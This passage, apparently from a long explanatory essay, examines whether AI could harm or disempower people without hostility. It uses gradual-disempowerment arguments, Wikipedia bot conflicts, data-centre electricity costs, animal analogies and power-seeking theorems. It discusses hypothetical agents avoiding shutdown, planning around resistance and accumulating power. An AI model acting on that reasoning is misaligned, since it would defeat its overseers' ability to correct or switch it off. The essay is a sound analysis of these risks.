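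The weakest part of this argument is the claim that a state will stop serving people once it no longer needs them. Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, though it was one before it found the oil. Many states also pay pensions to people who no longer work. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners have votes and working relatives, and that no state has yet been able to do without its population entirely. That is a fair answer, but it means that nobody has observed the case they fear. Laws and habits formed while people were needed may or may not last long afterwards.

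*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises another doubt, pointing out that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. assume that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose their influence. But building AI takes money and political stability. If millions of people lost their incomes, sales might fall, investors might withdraw and voters might block new data centres. Any of these could slow AI development before people had lost the power to do anything about it.

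Estimates of the danger are personal guesses. Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, sees a 50% chance that humanity will gradually give up control of the Earth to AI in a way that leads to extinction. Kulveit and colleagues give no probability, but they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

### Bots that undid each other's edits

Wikipedia provides a small example of machines without goals working against each other. Volunteers run programs called bots, which correct links, remove vandalism and do other repetitive jobs. In *Even Good Bots Fight*, Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2016) counted how often bots undid, or *reverted*, each other's changes in 13 language editions between 2001 and 2010.

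On the English Wikipedia, a bot reverted other bots 105 times on average over the ten years, while human editors reverted each other 3 times on average. But bots make far more edits, and reverts between bots came to about 0.2% of their edits, compared with 7.9% for people. Bots were more likely than people to revert each other in turn, and their exchanges lasted longer, in some cases for years. About a month typically passed between reverts, partly because bots work through the articles systematically. Tsvetkova and colleagues thought the likely cause of the conflicts was that volunteers created their bots separately, with no formal way of coordinating them.

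Geiger and Halfaker (2017), two researchers with long experience of Wikipedia, repeated the study with data up to 2016. Their paper, *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, concludes that very little of the apparent fighting between bots was really conflict. One supposed fight involved Xqbot and DarknessBot, which both repair redirects, the pages that send readers from an alternative title to the right article. When a human editor changed the title of the article on relations between Japan and the United States, Xqbot updated a redirect to match. Seven months later another editor changed the title back, and DarknessBot updated the redirect again. This counts as a revert, but the two bots were running the same code and doing the same job.

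Geiger and Halfaker found about 562,000 reverts between bots in the articles of seven language editions. In 94% of them, the reverted bot never reverted the other bot back. They estimate that at most 4% of the reverts were real conflicts, and more likely about 0.5%, or roughly 3,000. Tsvetkova and colleagues had themselves expected the conflict to end after 2013, when Wikipedia began to store links between languages in a central database.

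A few of the fights were real, however. A bot called Mathbot maintained lists of mathematicians and mathematical topics, and wrote each link in a long form that gave the name twice. Every month or two, another bot called FrescoBot found these links and shortened them, and Mathbot restored the long form at its next daily update. This happened 41 times between April 2010 and October 2012. The bots' developers did not disagree about what the bots should achieve, and one of them fixed the problem once someone noticed it.

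Two simple rules were enough to keep this going. Mathbot wrote its list in a certain format, and FrescoBot shortened any link that repeated itself. Neither bot was trying to defeat the other. If an administrator had locked the page, neither would have tried to find another way to edit it, so they resemble the fixed-rule controller from the power-grid example more than the planning one. The episode still meets Hammond and colleagues' definition of conflict if we count the developers as the parties, since both would have preferred the bots to stop undoing each other's work.

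The bots' lack of goals also made the problem easy to solve, because they did not resist when people changed their code. Wikipedia requires developers to get approval for their bots, and any administrator can block one that malfunctions. Wikipedians had already noticed and resolved every real conflict that Geiger and Halfaker found. A machine may be harder to stop when its owner is making money from it.

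### Who gets the electricity?

The bots wasted some computing time, but data centres use electricity that people may need. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems might outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities unaffordable even while the economy grows. This can happen even if no AI system wants energy, as long as companies can earn more from a unit of electricity than households can afford to pay for it.

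In an invented example, a region's power stations can supply 100 megawatts, and generating electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. At that price households use 60 megawatts, and they use 2 megawatts less for each cent the price rises. Then a company opens a data centre that needs 60 megawatts. It earns 40 cents from every kilowatt-hour, so it will pay up to that price.

Demand from households and the data centre now totals 120 megawatts. If the power company sells to whoever pays most, the price rises to 20 cents a kilowatt-hour, the point at which households have cut their use from 60 megawatts to 40. Households then pay $8,000 an hour, up a third from $6,000 before the data centre opened, even though they use a third less electricity.

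The effect on prices would be the same whether the data centre was training an AI or streaming films. An AI running there isn't seeking the electricity. The company buys it to provide services that customers pay for, whereas the bottle-making system in the earlier example took energy to pursue its own goal.

Who gains depends on who owns the power stations. At 20 cents, their owner makes a profit of 10 cents on each kilowatt-hour, or $10,000 an hour, which is more than the households' bill. If the town owned the stations, it could refund the households their bills and still have $2,000 an hour to insulate houses. If outside investors owned them, the households would be colder and poorer. The machines and the amount of electricity are the same in both cases, so the dispute is partly about how people divide the money.

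There are other ways to settle it. Another 20 megawatts of supply would bring the price back to 10 cents, if it cost no more to generate, but somebody would have to pay for the new power station and the lines. A regulator could also refuse to connect new data centres until there was enough supply, which would protect the households but hurt the company and its customers. Some people would be on both sides, such as a resident who works at the data centre and heats her house with electricity.

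A real dispute would be harder to analyse because electricity prices also rise for other reasons, such as expensive fuel or old power lines that need replacing. A higher household bill doesn't by itself show that a data centre caused the increase. To find out, someone would have to estimate what the bill would have been without the data centre and check how the power company divides its costs among its customers.

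### Is this really a conflict with AI?

In the electricity example, the households' goals clash with the company's. The AI is not a party to this clash, and it is the only one of the three with no intent at all. The company may foresee that some people will be unable to heat their houses. This would be side-effect harm, done by a company pursuing its own goals.

Critics can therefore object that such cases are conflicts among humans, carried out through machines. Mathbot's history supports them. Geiger and Halfaker found a deeper dispute involving the bot after the one over link formats. Mathbot listed links that Wikipedia's guidelines discouraged, and other bots kept changing them. This time the people behind the bots did disagree, and dozens of them argued for two months, writing about 17,500 words, before they agreed to keep two separate sets of lists. Anyone watching only the bots would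 have missed most of the conflict. Geiger and Halfaker recommend studying a bot and its developer as a single unit.

Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) argue in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* that the main risk from much more advanced AI is that it will amplify human intelligence, power and contradictions, rather than that it will have hostile intentions. They think societies have survived with inconsistent values and rules partly because institutions and people work slowly, and that faster machines would leave less time to correct mistakes.

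The objection is right about who the parties are, but it doesn't follow that somebody chose the outcome or that the people responsible could easily stop it. Suppose ten companies employ most of the workers in a region, and each could save $5 million a year by replacing its workers with AI. Because those workers would then have less to spend, each company that automates would also reduce the ten companies' combined profits by $8 million, with the loss shared equally. A company that automates therefore saves $5 million and loses $0.8 million from its own decision, so it gains $4.2 million whatever the others do. Yet if all ten automate, each saves $5 million but loses $8 million, which leaves each company $3 million worse off and the workers without their jobs.

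One conscientious manager could not prevent this. If her company kept its workers while the other nine automated, it would lose $7.2 million instead of $3 million and might go bankrupt. Each manager is still responsible for her own decision, but none of them chose the result. The result might be different if, for example, automation made goods cheap enough for people to buy more of them even on lower incomes.

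The ten companies could escape by agreeing to keep their workers, as long as someone enforced the agreement. Countries have sometimes made similar agreements. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. People can stop structural harm, but they usually have to act together. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI would weaken the institutions people need for this. If the ten companies no longer employ anyone, they may gain political power while their former workers lose it.

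A market may also be hard to stop because it adjusts when people defend themselves. If a county refuses to connect a data centre, the company can apply in the next one. If the government taxes its electricity, the company can lobby for an exemption. Kulveit and colleagues expect that the more money a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get round it. Because the company's managers do this planning, the residents face something that behaves more like an opponent than a flood, even though the computers in the data centre have no goals. The residents can at least negotiate with those managers or vote for a stricter regulator. If the company gave the job of finding cheap electricity to an AI that could plan, the AI would have a goal, and the residents would have to deal with its plans as well.

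## Bees and honey, ants and other animal analogies

People often take what other animals need without any ill will. Writers on AI use such cases as evidence of how a powerful machine might treat people, but they draw opposite conclusions. Some think the history of people and animals shows that a stronger party can ruin a weaker one without hating it. Others point out that people protect some animals because those animals are useful, and never notice most of the rest.

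### The colony's winter stores

A honeybee colony lives on stored honey through the winter, when few flowers are open. Suppose a colony has 40 kilograms in August and needs 25 to last until spring, and a beekeeper takes 35. He has nothing against the bees and may even be fond of them, but they will starve unless he feeds them. People use this case to argue that conflict doesn't require hatred. The beekeeper and the colony want the same honey, and the colony loses the same amount whether or not he hates bees. An AI that doesn't hate people might likewise take what they need to survive.

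The keeper's and the bees' goals conflict over every kilogram of honey, but the colony's life is in danger only if he takes more than 15. If he took 15, the bees would lose honey they had worked for but keep the 25 kilograms they need. Colonies often store more than they use in a good summer, which is why people can keep bees for years without starving them.

The case also meets the narrower definitions of conflict, which require the parties to act against each other. Bees sting people who open the hive, and keepers blow smoke into the hive, which masks the scent that alarmed bees use to call others to attack.

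However, the example supports only the weakest reading of "without intent", that the stronger party isn't hostile. The keeper still has emotions and needs. He enjoys honey, or sells it to pay the rent. Boudry could accept the example and reply that the keeper takes honey because he is an animal with appetites, and that a computer has none.

The keeper also has intentions. By the test that Ward and colleagues propose, he intends to get the honey, because he would leave the hive shut if a neighbour were certain to give him 35 kilograms. The colony's loss of honey is hardly a side effect, since he gains exactly what it loses. If the colony starved, that would be a side effect, because he would take the honey even if the bees were certain to die that winter anyway, so their death is not one of his reasons. Most keepers try to prevent starvation, because a dead colony makes no honey the next summer.

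### A machine in place of the keeper

Beekeepers spin honey out of the comb in a centrifuge called an extractor. Suppose one builds an automatic version and fixes it to the hive. On 1 August each year it lifts out the combs, spins out 35 kilograms of honey and puts the combs back. The colony loses as much honey as it did when the beekeeper took it, although the machine has no appetite and feels nothing. The machine doesn't pursue honey either, since it would keep opening the empty hive every August if the bees moved to a hollow tree.

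Somebody built the extractor because he wanted honey, so he is still a party to the conflict, with needs and intentions, even if he no longer goes near the hive. This version therefore supports the claim that a machine without goals can take what others need on its owner's behalf, but not the claim that such a clash can arise when nobody wants anything.

The owner's intentions could explain less of the harm than this. Suppose he meant to take only the surplus and leave the bees the 25 kilograms of honey they need, but the machine's scale reads 20 kilograms too high, so it leaves them 5. Or suppose he dies and a solar panel keeps the extractor running, so every August it takes honey that nobody will eat. No living person then intends the colony's loss, but it is also hard to say who the bees are in conflict with. The extractor harms them in the one-sided way that lead in a water pipe harms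 a child.

A more advanced extractor might be able to plan. Its task is to collect 35 kilograms of honey a year from the local bees by whatever method works. If the colony moves to the hollow tree, the machine looks for it there. It might also clip the queen's wing, as some keepers do to stop her flying off with a swarm. The machine has a goal without having an appetite, and it adjusts when the bees try to protect themselves. This version most resembles the systems Omohundro and Bostrom worry about. If such a machine is possible, a goal can be enough to cause conflict even when the machine has no need for the honey.

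The original example is evidence about the world because beekeepers really do take honey from bees, but the planning extractor is a thought experiment. Anyone who doubts that a machine can pursue a goal without drives of its own will doubt this example too. The more we change the example to resemble AI, the more it depends on what we already believe about machines rather than on what we know about bees.

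### The parable of the bees

The legal scholar Kiel Brennan-Marquez uses bees to argue that a powerful AI would probably not destroy or subjugate people, even if its goals differed from theirs. In his parable, set in 10,000 BC, learned bees write papers warning that humans will soon be powerful enough to reshape the world and may wipe out the bees, deliberately or by accident. Brennan-Marquez thinks the bees would be right that there was a risk but would exaggerate it because they overlooked pollination. People can't easily replace that service, so they have a reason to keep bees alive. An AI might similarly find people worth keeping, or might keep them in case they proved useful later.

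He sorts most relations between parties with different goals into three kinds, none of them catastrophic:

- *Mutualism*, in which both sides benefit. Ethiopian wolves walk among gelada monkeys without eating their young, although the young would be easy prey. Researchers think that the monkeys help the wolves find rodents and that the wolves keep other predators away.
- *Avoidance*, in which each side finds it cheaper to stay away than to fight. Swimmers and jellyfish can hurt each other, but a diver who meets a jellyfish usually just swims somewhere else.
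- *Indifference*, in which the stronger party pays the weaker one no attention, as people mostly do with plankton.

Brennan-Marquez admits that indifference can be deadly. People have destroyed many rainforest species without meaning to, and an AI that wanted to turn the Earth into a perfect sphere would probably destroy humanity too. An AI that only wanted to master Go might leave people alone. He also accepts that mutualism with an AI might look like farming, with people as the livestock. He doesn't think this would have to be a catastrophe, and gives the example of domestic cats, which no longer have to spend energy looking for food.

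Critics of such comparisons reply that bees are a poor example of the benefits of being useful. Beekeepers choose which bees breed, sometimes by artificially inseminating the queens. They move hives to wherever crops need pollinating, take the honey, and kill queens and colonies that are sick or hard to manage. People in the same position might be numerous and well fed, but someone else would choose their partners, decide where they lived and kill the ones who caused trouble. Bales would probably call this domination, and it is compatible with everything in the parable. Brennan-Marquez's argument therefore gives more reason to expect that people would survive than that they would live well.

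A bee colony can at least leave its keeper, and sometimes does, but it has to abandon its young and its stores, and most new colonies in the wild die within a year. The biologist Thomas Seeley has said that everyone agrees free-living bees have an easier life, and that people disagree only about whether beekeepers could afford to let them have it. But others do dispute that free-living bees have it easier. *Don't Eat Honey* calls honey by far the worst of the common animal products, while *eating honey is probably fine actually* argues that farmed bees probably have lives worth living. Neither essay is about AI, but their disagreement matters here because two people can agree on everything a keeper does and still disagree about whether bees are better off with him.

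### Syrup, lifespans and colony numbers

Many beekeepers take most of the honey and feed the colony sugar syrup instead, but others leave it enough honey for the winter. Syrup replaces the energy in honey but lacks some of its other substances. One of these comes from pollen, and researchers at the University of Illinois reported in 2013 that it activates genes that help bees break down poisons, including some pesticides.

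Critics also cite a halving of worker bees' lifespan over fifty years, a figure that comes from bees kept in laboratory cages rather than hives. The entomologists Anthony Nearman and Dennis vanEngelsdorp reported in 2022 that their caged bees lived about half as long as caged bees in experiments from the 1970s. They had taken the bees from their hives just before they emerged as adults, so rough treatment later in life can't explain the difference. Breeding might explain it, and so might diseases or pesticides that reached the larvae. Without a similar comparison for wild bees, we can't tell how much of the decline is due to beekeeping.

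The number of colonies shows even less about how bees fare, because it depends largely on how many hives people want. The United States had about 6 million honeybee colonies in 1947 and has since lost about 3.5 million of them. Worldwide, though, the number of managed hives has risen since the 1960s, according to the United Nations. American keepers often lose a third or more of their colonies in a year and replace them by dividing the survivors. A country could therefore have the same number of hives every spring even if many colonies died each winter.

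### Why leave the bees anything?

A selfish keeper may have good reason to leave a colony enough to live on. Suppose our colony makes 40 kilograms of honey each year, and the keeper sells it for $10 a kilogram. He earns $1,500 if he takes the spare 15 kilograms every year for ten years, but only $400 if he takes all 40 in the first year and the colony dies. As long as he cares about later years and can't replace the colony, greed alone is enough reason to spare it.

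If the beekeeper can buy a new colony for $150, however, he does better by taking all the honey and starting again each spring. That earns him $250 a year, compared with $150 for leaving the bees their winter stores. If he can also feed them through the winter on $40 worth of syrup, he will do that instead, because it earns him $360. He is equally selfish and feels the same way about bees in each case, but whether they live depends on what it costs to feed or replace them.

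European beekeepers who used straw hives often killed a colony with sulphur fumes to get its honey. Hives with removable frames, which spread in the nineteenth century, let keepers take the honey without destroying the colony, so more bees could survive the harvest without keepers becoming any kinder.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) applies the same reasoning to a superintelligence that wants what people produce. If it takes too much, people will produce less. They might refuse to produce zinc, for example, unless it pays them in advance. A patient superintelligence would therefore leave them enough to stay productive. Even if it enslaved them, it would give them food, healthcare and education whenever this let it take more from them in the long term. On this argument, self-interest would limit the harm to people, but they could still be enslaved.

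The argument also fails if the machine can get zinc more cheaply without people. Horses became less useful to people in the same way in the twentieth century. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules around 1920, but only about 3 million by 1960, after tractors and cars had taken over most of their work. Farmers stopped breeding animals they no longer needed, without any hostility toward them.

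### The anthill and the dam

The physicist Stephen Hawking gave a well-known version of the ant analogy while answering questions from the public on Reddit in October 2015. He said that the real risk with AI "isn't malice but competence" (Future of Life Institute, *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*). In his example, someone in charge of a hydroelectric project probably doesn't hate ants, but will still flood an anthill if it is in the area the project needs to flood.

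Unlike the beekeeper, the engineer in this example wants nothing the animals make. She would flood the valley whether or not any ants lived there, so their deaths are a side effect. She still has needs, emotions and a plan, so the analogy doesn't show that a machine without them would behave the same way. But it illustrates the indifference that Yudkowsky fears better than the honey case does.

The ants are also worse off than the bees because the engineer wants nothing from them. The keeper has a reason to watch over his colony because he loses money if it starves, but the engineer loses nothing when the ants drown. Someone who is in the way of a project can therefore be in more danger than someone who has to be alive to produce what others want to take.

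People who use the ant analogy often add that humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace, an AI researcher whose example Brennan-Marquez discusses, thinks the usual explanation is wrong because ants have plenty to offer. They could clean the inside of pipes, find leaks, carry glue into cracks or chase away other insects. A colony of a million ants eats about 2 kilograms of food a day, which costs about $3, so Grace guesses people could hire one for $5. She estimates it could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for that price, while light cleaning by people in the United States costs about $35 an hour.

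Grace thinks people don't make this deal because they can't explain it to the ants. If a householder could tell the ants in his kitchen that he would put honey in the garden once they left, he wouldn't have to buy poison and they would survive. She thinks this obstacle to trade would not exist between AI and people, because an AI could talk to us. Monkeys at a temple in Bali trade with people even without language, by stealing tourists' belongings and returning them in exchange for food.

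Her critics reply that communication isn't enough. People can teach a dog to herd sheep or act in films, but the owner keeps the money and gives the dog a biscuit. For trade to be worthwhile, both sides must also be able to keep a bargain, the weaker side must have something useful to do, and the stronger side must have no cheaper way to get it done. People could meet the first two conditions with an AI. The third might hold for a while and then fail, as it did for horses. Grace accepts that AI may eventually do everything people can, but doubts that this will happen just as AI becomes very powerful. Ants can still do jobs that people can't, and people may likewise keep some useful skills for a long time.

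Some deals would also be bad for the ants. Ants that had lived in a kitchen for years would do well to accept the offer "Leave the kitchen or I will poison you," but they would lose their home. The stronger side might not offer even such a deal, which is why Goldstein leaves anthills out of his bargaining model.

### The sparrows that wanted an owl

Bostrom opens his 2014 book *Superintelligence* with a fable about sparrows. The birds are tired after days of building nests, and they imagine having an owl that could build for them, look after their young and watch for the neighbourhood cat. They decide to find an owl's egg or an abandoned chick and raise it. One sparrow suggests that they first work out how to tame an owl, but the others think finding an egg will be hard enough and fly off to search for one. The few who stay behind soon discover how hard it is to plan the taming without an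 owl to practise on, and Bostrom doesn't say how the story ends.

The fable is mainly about the order in which the sparrows do things. In this respect it fits AI better than the bee analogy does, because the sparrows choose to bring an owl into the flock, just as companies choose to build AI, whereas bees did not invite the first beekeeper.

Bostrom's fable of the sparrows and the owl fits less well as an example of conflict without needs. The owl doesn't have to hate sparrows to eat them, but it has to be hungry, and readers probably assume the hunger without noticing. Boudry and Friederich could object that natural selection made the owl a predator and that nothing comparable has happened to a computer. We can change the fable to meet this objection. Suppose the sparrows raise a large bird that eats only fruit, and ask it to build as many nests as it can. It strips their tree of twigs and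 breaks the branches that hold their own nests. The danger now comes from the bird's task and strength, not from its appetite. This version is less frightening than Bostrom's, which suggests that his fable is frightening partly because owls eat small birds.

### If ants gave the orders

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer asks what would happen if ants had somehow made people serve them. He wrote seven short fictional memoirs by people who do what the ants want, in different senses of the phrase. Nobody in the memoirs hates ants or competes with them for land, but the ants often do badly.

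In the first memoir, people build bridges for the ants and spear any anteater that comes near. When the ants start dying of a disease, the people keep building bridges because they have never studied anything else. In the second, people get their satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed them on huge farms and release them next to the colonies. Some anteaters eat many ants before anyone kills them. The people regret this, but the arrangement gives them the most satisfaction on average. The ants have no concept of an anteater farm, so nobody could explain to them what had gone wrong.

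The next three memoirs describe attempts to make people safer by restricting them. In one, people may study the fungus that is killing the ants but not act on what they learn. In another, they may only pass on information. In the third, they may take only actions that an ant would recognise, so they can, for instance, lead an infected ant away from its colony but can't develop a medicine. Many colonies die in all three cases.

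The ants do better in the last two memoirs. In the sixth, people fill laboratories on Mars with scientists working to protect the ants, but treat the anthill as sacred and never change it, so the ants can never leave Earth. In the seventh, a council tries to work out what ants would want if they understood as much as people do. It decides they would like to travel at nearly the speed of light. Conitzer doubts there is any fact about what such ants would want, because an ant that understood spaceships would no longer be much like an ant.

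Conitzer concludes that many current methods of aligning AI would not be enough for a machine as far beyond people as people are beyond ants, though they may be useful for more modest systems. The second memoir is the most relevant to the question of conflict. The people in it have needs, emotions and intentions, and they even want to protect the ants, yet their pursuit of satisfaction puts the ants in danger. The fungus is a different problem, because people neither cause the disease nor gain from it. Their goals don't clash with the ants' over it, but the ants still die, so the absence of conflict with a more capable party doesn't guarantee its help.

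The table compares the cases by what the weaker party loses and what the stronger one is like.

| Case | What is taken | Emotions of the stronger party | Its needs | Its intent | How the weaker party fares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beekeeper and bees | Honey | Yes, but no hatred | Yes | To get the honey | Lives if the keeper leaves or feeds it enough |
| Fixed-rule extractor and bees | Honey | None | None | None, though its owner wants honey | Loses the same honey, but is safe if it moves |
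| Planning extractor and bees | Honey | None | None | To get the honey | Loses the same honey, and moving may not help |
| Engineer and anthill | Land | Yes, but none about the ants | Yes | To flood the valley | Drowns |
| Owl and sparrows | Perhaps their lives | Possibly | Yes, food | To hunt, if it does | Bostrom leaves it open |
| People serving ants | Usually nothing | Yes | Yes | To serve the ants | Often dies of disease or is eaten by anteaters |

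Every stronger party in the table that exists in real life has needs. The two that don't are imaginary machines.

### From possible to likely

The beekeeper comes into conflict with his bees without hating them, which is enough to refute the claim that conflict requires hatred. To show how likely an AI is to harm people, we would need to know how often cases like his turn out badly and whether AI is a similar case.

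Brennan-Marquez argues that relations between species rarely end in catastrophe, and that AI will probably follow the same pattern. But even if nearly all such relations are harmless, a species can be in danger because it has so many of them. Suppose a species lives alongside 1,000 others, and each has a 0.1% chance of wiping it out. On average, 99.9% of these relations would be harmless, but if the chances are independent, the species has a 63% chance of being destroyed by at least one of them. The worried bees in the parable would have needed to know about humans in particular, because knowing that other species, such as jellyfish, were harmless would not have told them whether humans were.

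The count is also biased because it leaves out animals that people have already wiped out. Bees, jellyfish and plankton are still here, but people hunted the great auk, a flightless seabird, to extinction in the nineteenth century for its meat and feathers.

Brennan-Marquez replies to people who think AI is a special case that greater ability makes it easier to avoid or cooperate with a weaker party, as well as to destroy it. That is true, but it matters which becomes easier by more. Suppose an AI needs 2 units of resources a year to avoid people and 50 units to eliminate them. Eliminating them saves resources only after 25 years. If better technology cuts both amounts to a tenth, it still takes 25 years, as his argument implies. But if avoiding people now takes 1 unit a year and eliminating them takes 1 unit in total, eliminating them saves resources after only a year. We can't tell from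 bees or jellyfish which of these cases is closer to the truth.

The analogies that frighten people have a similar weakness, because they often suggest that the more intelligent species controls what happens to the less intelligent one. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) gives a counterexample. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but they have never decided the fate of mice. Human power over other animals also depends on organised groups and technology, though Carlsmith points out that AI systems could form groups and invent technology too. He still thinks people should be extremely cautious about creating agents much more intelligent than themselves.

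It is also easy to choose an animal that suits one's conclusion, such as plankton if one expects an AI to ignore people, or bees if one expects it to use them. Conitzer is unusually careful with his comparison to ants. He admits that ants could never have made people serve them, and that people build AI, whereas people and ants both evolved. He uses the comparison only to ask what success would look like, not how to achieve it. Cupitt, in *Thinking through human-honeybee relations, honey production, and large-scale AI systems*, uses honey for a different purpose, to rethink how AI systems consume energy and data.

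The most important difference for judging how likely conflict is may well be that people build AI. The bees had no influence over what keepers would want or how much honey they would leave, whereas AI developers have some influence over what their systems pursue and can test a system before giving it control of anything people need. Developers may use that influence badly, or training may go wrong in ways they don't notice, but we would have to study the machines to find out.

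## How many goals would bring an AI into conflict with people

Researchers can study machines that don't exist yet by asking what share of the goals they could have would bring them into conflict with people. The larger that share, the more precisely developers have to set an AI's goals to avoid conflict.

Two goals can clash even if they don't look opposed. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy them both, but they become rivals if there isn't enough energy for all the painting and cutting. The argument from scarce resources implies that a great many goals can conflict in this way. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to formalize part of that argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

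### A fork with four endings

Suppose a robot comes to a fork. If it turns left, an engineer switches it off for good. If it turns right, it reaches a corridor and can choose to spend the rest of its time in the library, the workshop or the garden. A goal in this example is a way of scoring the four endings.

Four endings can be ranked from best to worst in 24 ways. Being off comes first in 6 of them, and one of the three rooms comes first in the other 18. So for three-quarters of the rankings, the robot does best by turning right.

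We can see why by swapping scores in a goal that favours turning left, such as one that scores being off at 10, the library at 3, the workshop at 2 and the garden at 1. If we swap the score of being off with that of any of the other three, the robot should turn right. Every goal that favours the left therefore has three partners that favour the right.

Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this for Markov decision processes, the kind of model Russell used for his coffee robot. Roughly, if one branch contains a copy of everything the other offers, at least as many ways of reassigning the scores favour the larger branch as the smaller one. They define a state's *power* as how well an agent starting there could do on average across many goals. If each ending's score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, being off averages 0.5 and the best of the three rooms averages 0.75,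 so the corridor has more power.

The theorem is partly a reply to people like LeCun and Zador, who suspect that others are projecting human instincts onto machines. The robot at the fork has no instincts, and it tends to stay on because of how the endings are laid out. Turner and colleagues use the example of Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts chase the player. For most ways of scoring the game, including ones unrelated to the usual points, the best strategy avoids dying immediately, because a living player can still reach thousands of different endings.

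However, this tendency depends on how much the robot cares about the future. A robot that cared only about the next moment would compare being off with standing in the corridor, and each option would be preferred in half of all rankings.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem describes optimal agents, which always find the best route to their goal. Turner and colleagues caution that trained systems rarely do this in complicated environments, where they also can't see everything that matters. The researchers expect the main conclusions to still apply to trained systems, and a chapter of Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to systems that learn.

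The result's most limiting assumption is that every reassignment of the scores counts equally. Developers don't assign scores at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good goal, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, credits Ben Garfinkel with a comparison to cars. Most ways of arranging a car's parts don't produce a working car, but this is no reason to think a particular car won't start.

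The philosopher David Thorstad makes a similar objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He says that he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If we swapped the values he gives to these outcomes, he would rather rob her. If we added blackmail and murder to the list, most of the possible swaps would favour some crime, but he would be no more likely to commit one.

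Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how we divide up the possible endings. Suppose the engineer puts the robot into a permanent sleep instead of switching it off, and while asleep it can count sheep in any of ten ways. There are now 13 possible endings, and the robot is asleep in 10 of them. For 77% of the rankings, it does best by going to sleep. If counting endings is a sound way to predict behavior, engineers can make AI safer by offering it a place like this, which Thorstad calls Dreamland in his version. But if a sensible robot would see the ten ways of counting sheep as much the same, we can learn little about what it will do from the number of endings on each side.

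A defender of the theorem could reply that the things a working robot can bring about differ more from one another than a sleeping robot's dreams do. That is plausible, but it assumes something about what machines will care about, and counting goals was meant to avoid such assumptions.

Power in this technical sense also differs from power over people. A robot whose goal is to save the whales has reason to seek this kind of power too. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they say nobody yet formally understands when seeking power disempowers other agents.

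Seeking more power sometimes doesn't even serve an agent's own goals. In one of their examples, one move leads to a state with a power of 0.75 and another to a state with a power of 0.67, yet the second move is best with probability two-thirds. A traveller might face a similar choice between a central station with trains to three towns and a stop with direct buses to two of them. The station offers more options, but someone going to either of those two towns should take the bus.

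### If we knew nothing about its desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asks how much we could predict about an agent if we had no idea what it wanted. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and draws her desires at random, giving each way the world could turn out a score for how much she desires it. Every outcome has the same expected score, high and low scores are equally likely, and one score gives no information about another. Gallow doubts that an intelligent machine must have desires, or that training would leave them random, but he grants both for the sake of argument.

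He finds that in a one-off choice between two acts with different expected results, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other. The robot at the fork has a reason to stay on because it can choose again later, which is why most goals favoured turning right. If chance decided instead which of the three rooms it ended up in, its goal would be as likely to favour the left as the right.

Gallow finds that random desires still leave Sia with three biases. One is towards acts that leave less to chance. Suppose she can choose either of two certain outcomes or a coin toss between two others. The value of the coin toss is the average of its two outcomes' values. An average is less likely to be extreme, so the coin toss is less often the best option. If the values of the outcomes follow a bell curve, she will choose the coin toss about 30% of the time and each certain outcome about 35% of the time.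 This bias wouldn't necessarily make her protect herself because, as Gallow points out, keeping a novel and disruptive agent alive may leave more to chance than ending its life.

The agent is also biased towards keeping her present desires, something also on Bostrom's list. But Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

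The remaining bias is towards acts that give Sia more choices later, which fits the theorem about the fork. Gallow says this differs from a bias towards survival, resources or power, although they may overlap in particular decisions. According to Thorstad, Gallow also argues that disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with.

Gallow finds no bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources. For example, if Sia wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources or making herself more intelligent would just delay the milk. He concludes that the three biases he does find give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligence.

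His results are not very reassuring, though. He also proves that in a realistic one-off decision between four acts, Sia has at least a 12.5% chance of choosing any given one. If one of the four would destroy humanity, that would be a terrible risk. Gallow undermines the claim that we can know from general principles what a machine will tend to choose.

### Power as a wider range of options

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, replies that there is still some truth in the idea that most agents have a reason to seek power. He considers an agent that always maximises expected utility but has randomly generated goals, and he measures its power by the range of results it can bring about, including results that depend partly on chance. How strongly the agent favours power depends on how the more powerful position differs from the weaker one:

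- If it offers everything the weaker position does and something more, the agent is more likely to choose it than the weaker one.
- If it lets the agent do better in every direction, whatever it wants, the agent is practically certain to choose it.
- If it offers a wider range but of different outcomes, the agent is at least as likely to choose it, but may be no more likely.

For the last case, Tarsney gives an example with three outcomes, A, B and C. The first branch gives a 1/2 chance of A and a 1/3 chance of B. The second lets the agent choose between a 1/3 chance of A with a 1/2 chance of B, and a 1/6 chance of A with a 2/3 chance of B. The chance of C is always 1/6. An agent that prefers A to B takes the first branch, and an agent that prefers B takes the second. Half of random agents go each way, so the extra choice doesn't make the second branch more popular.

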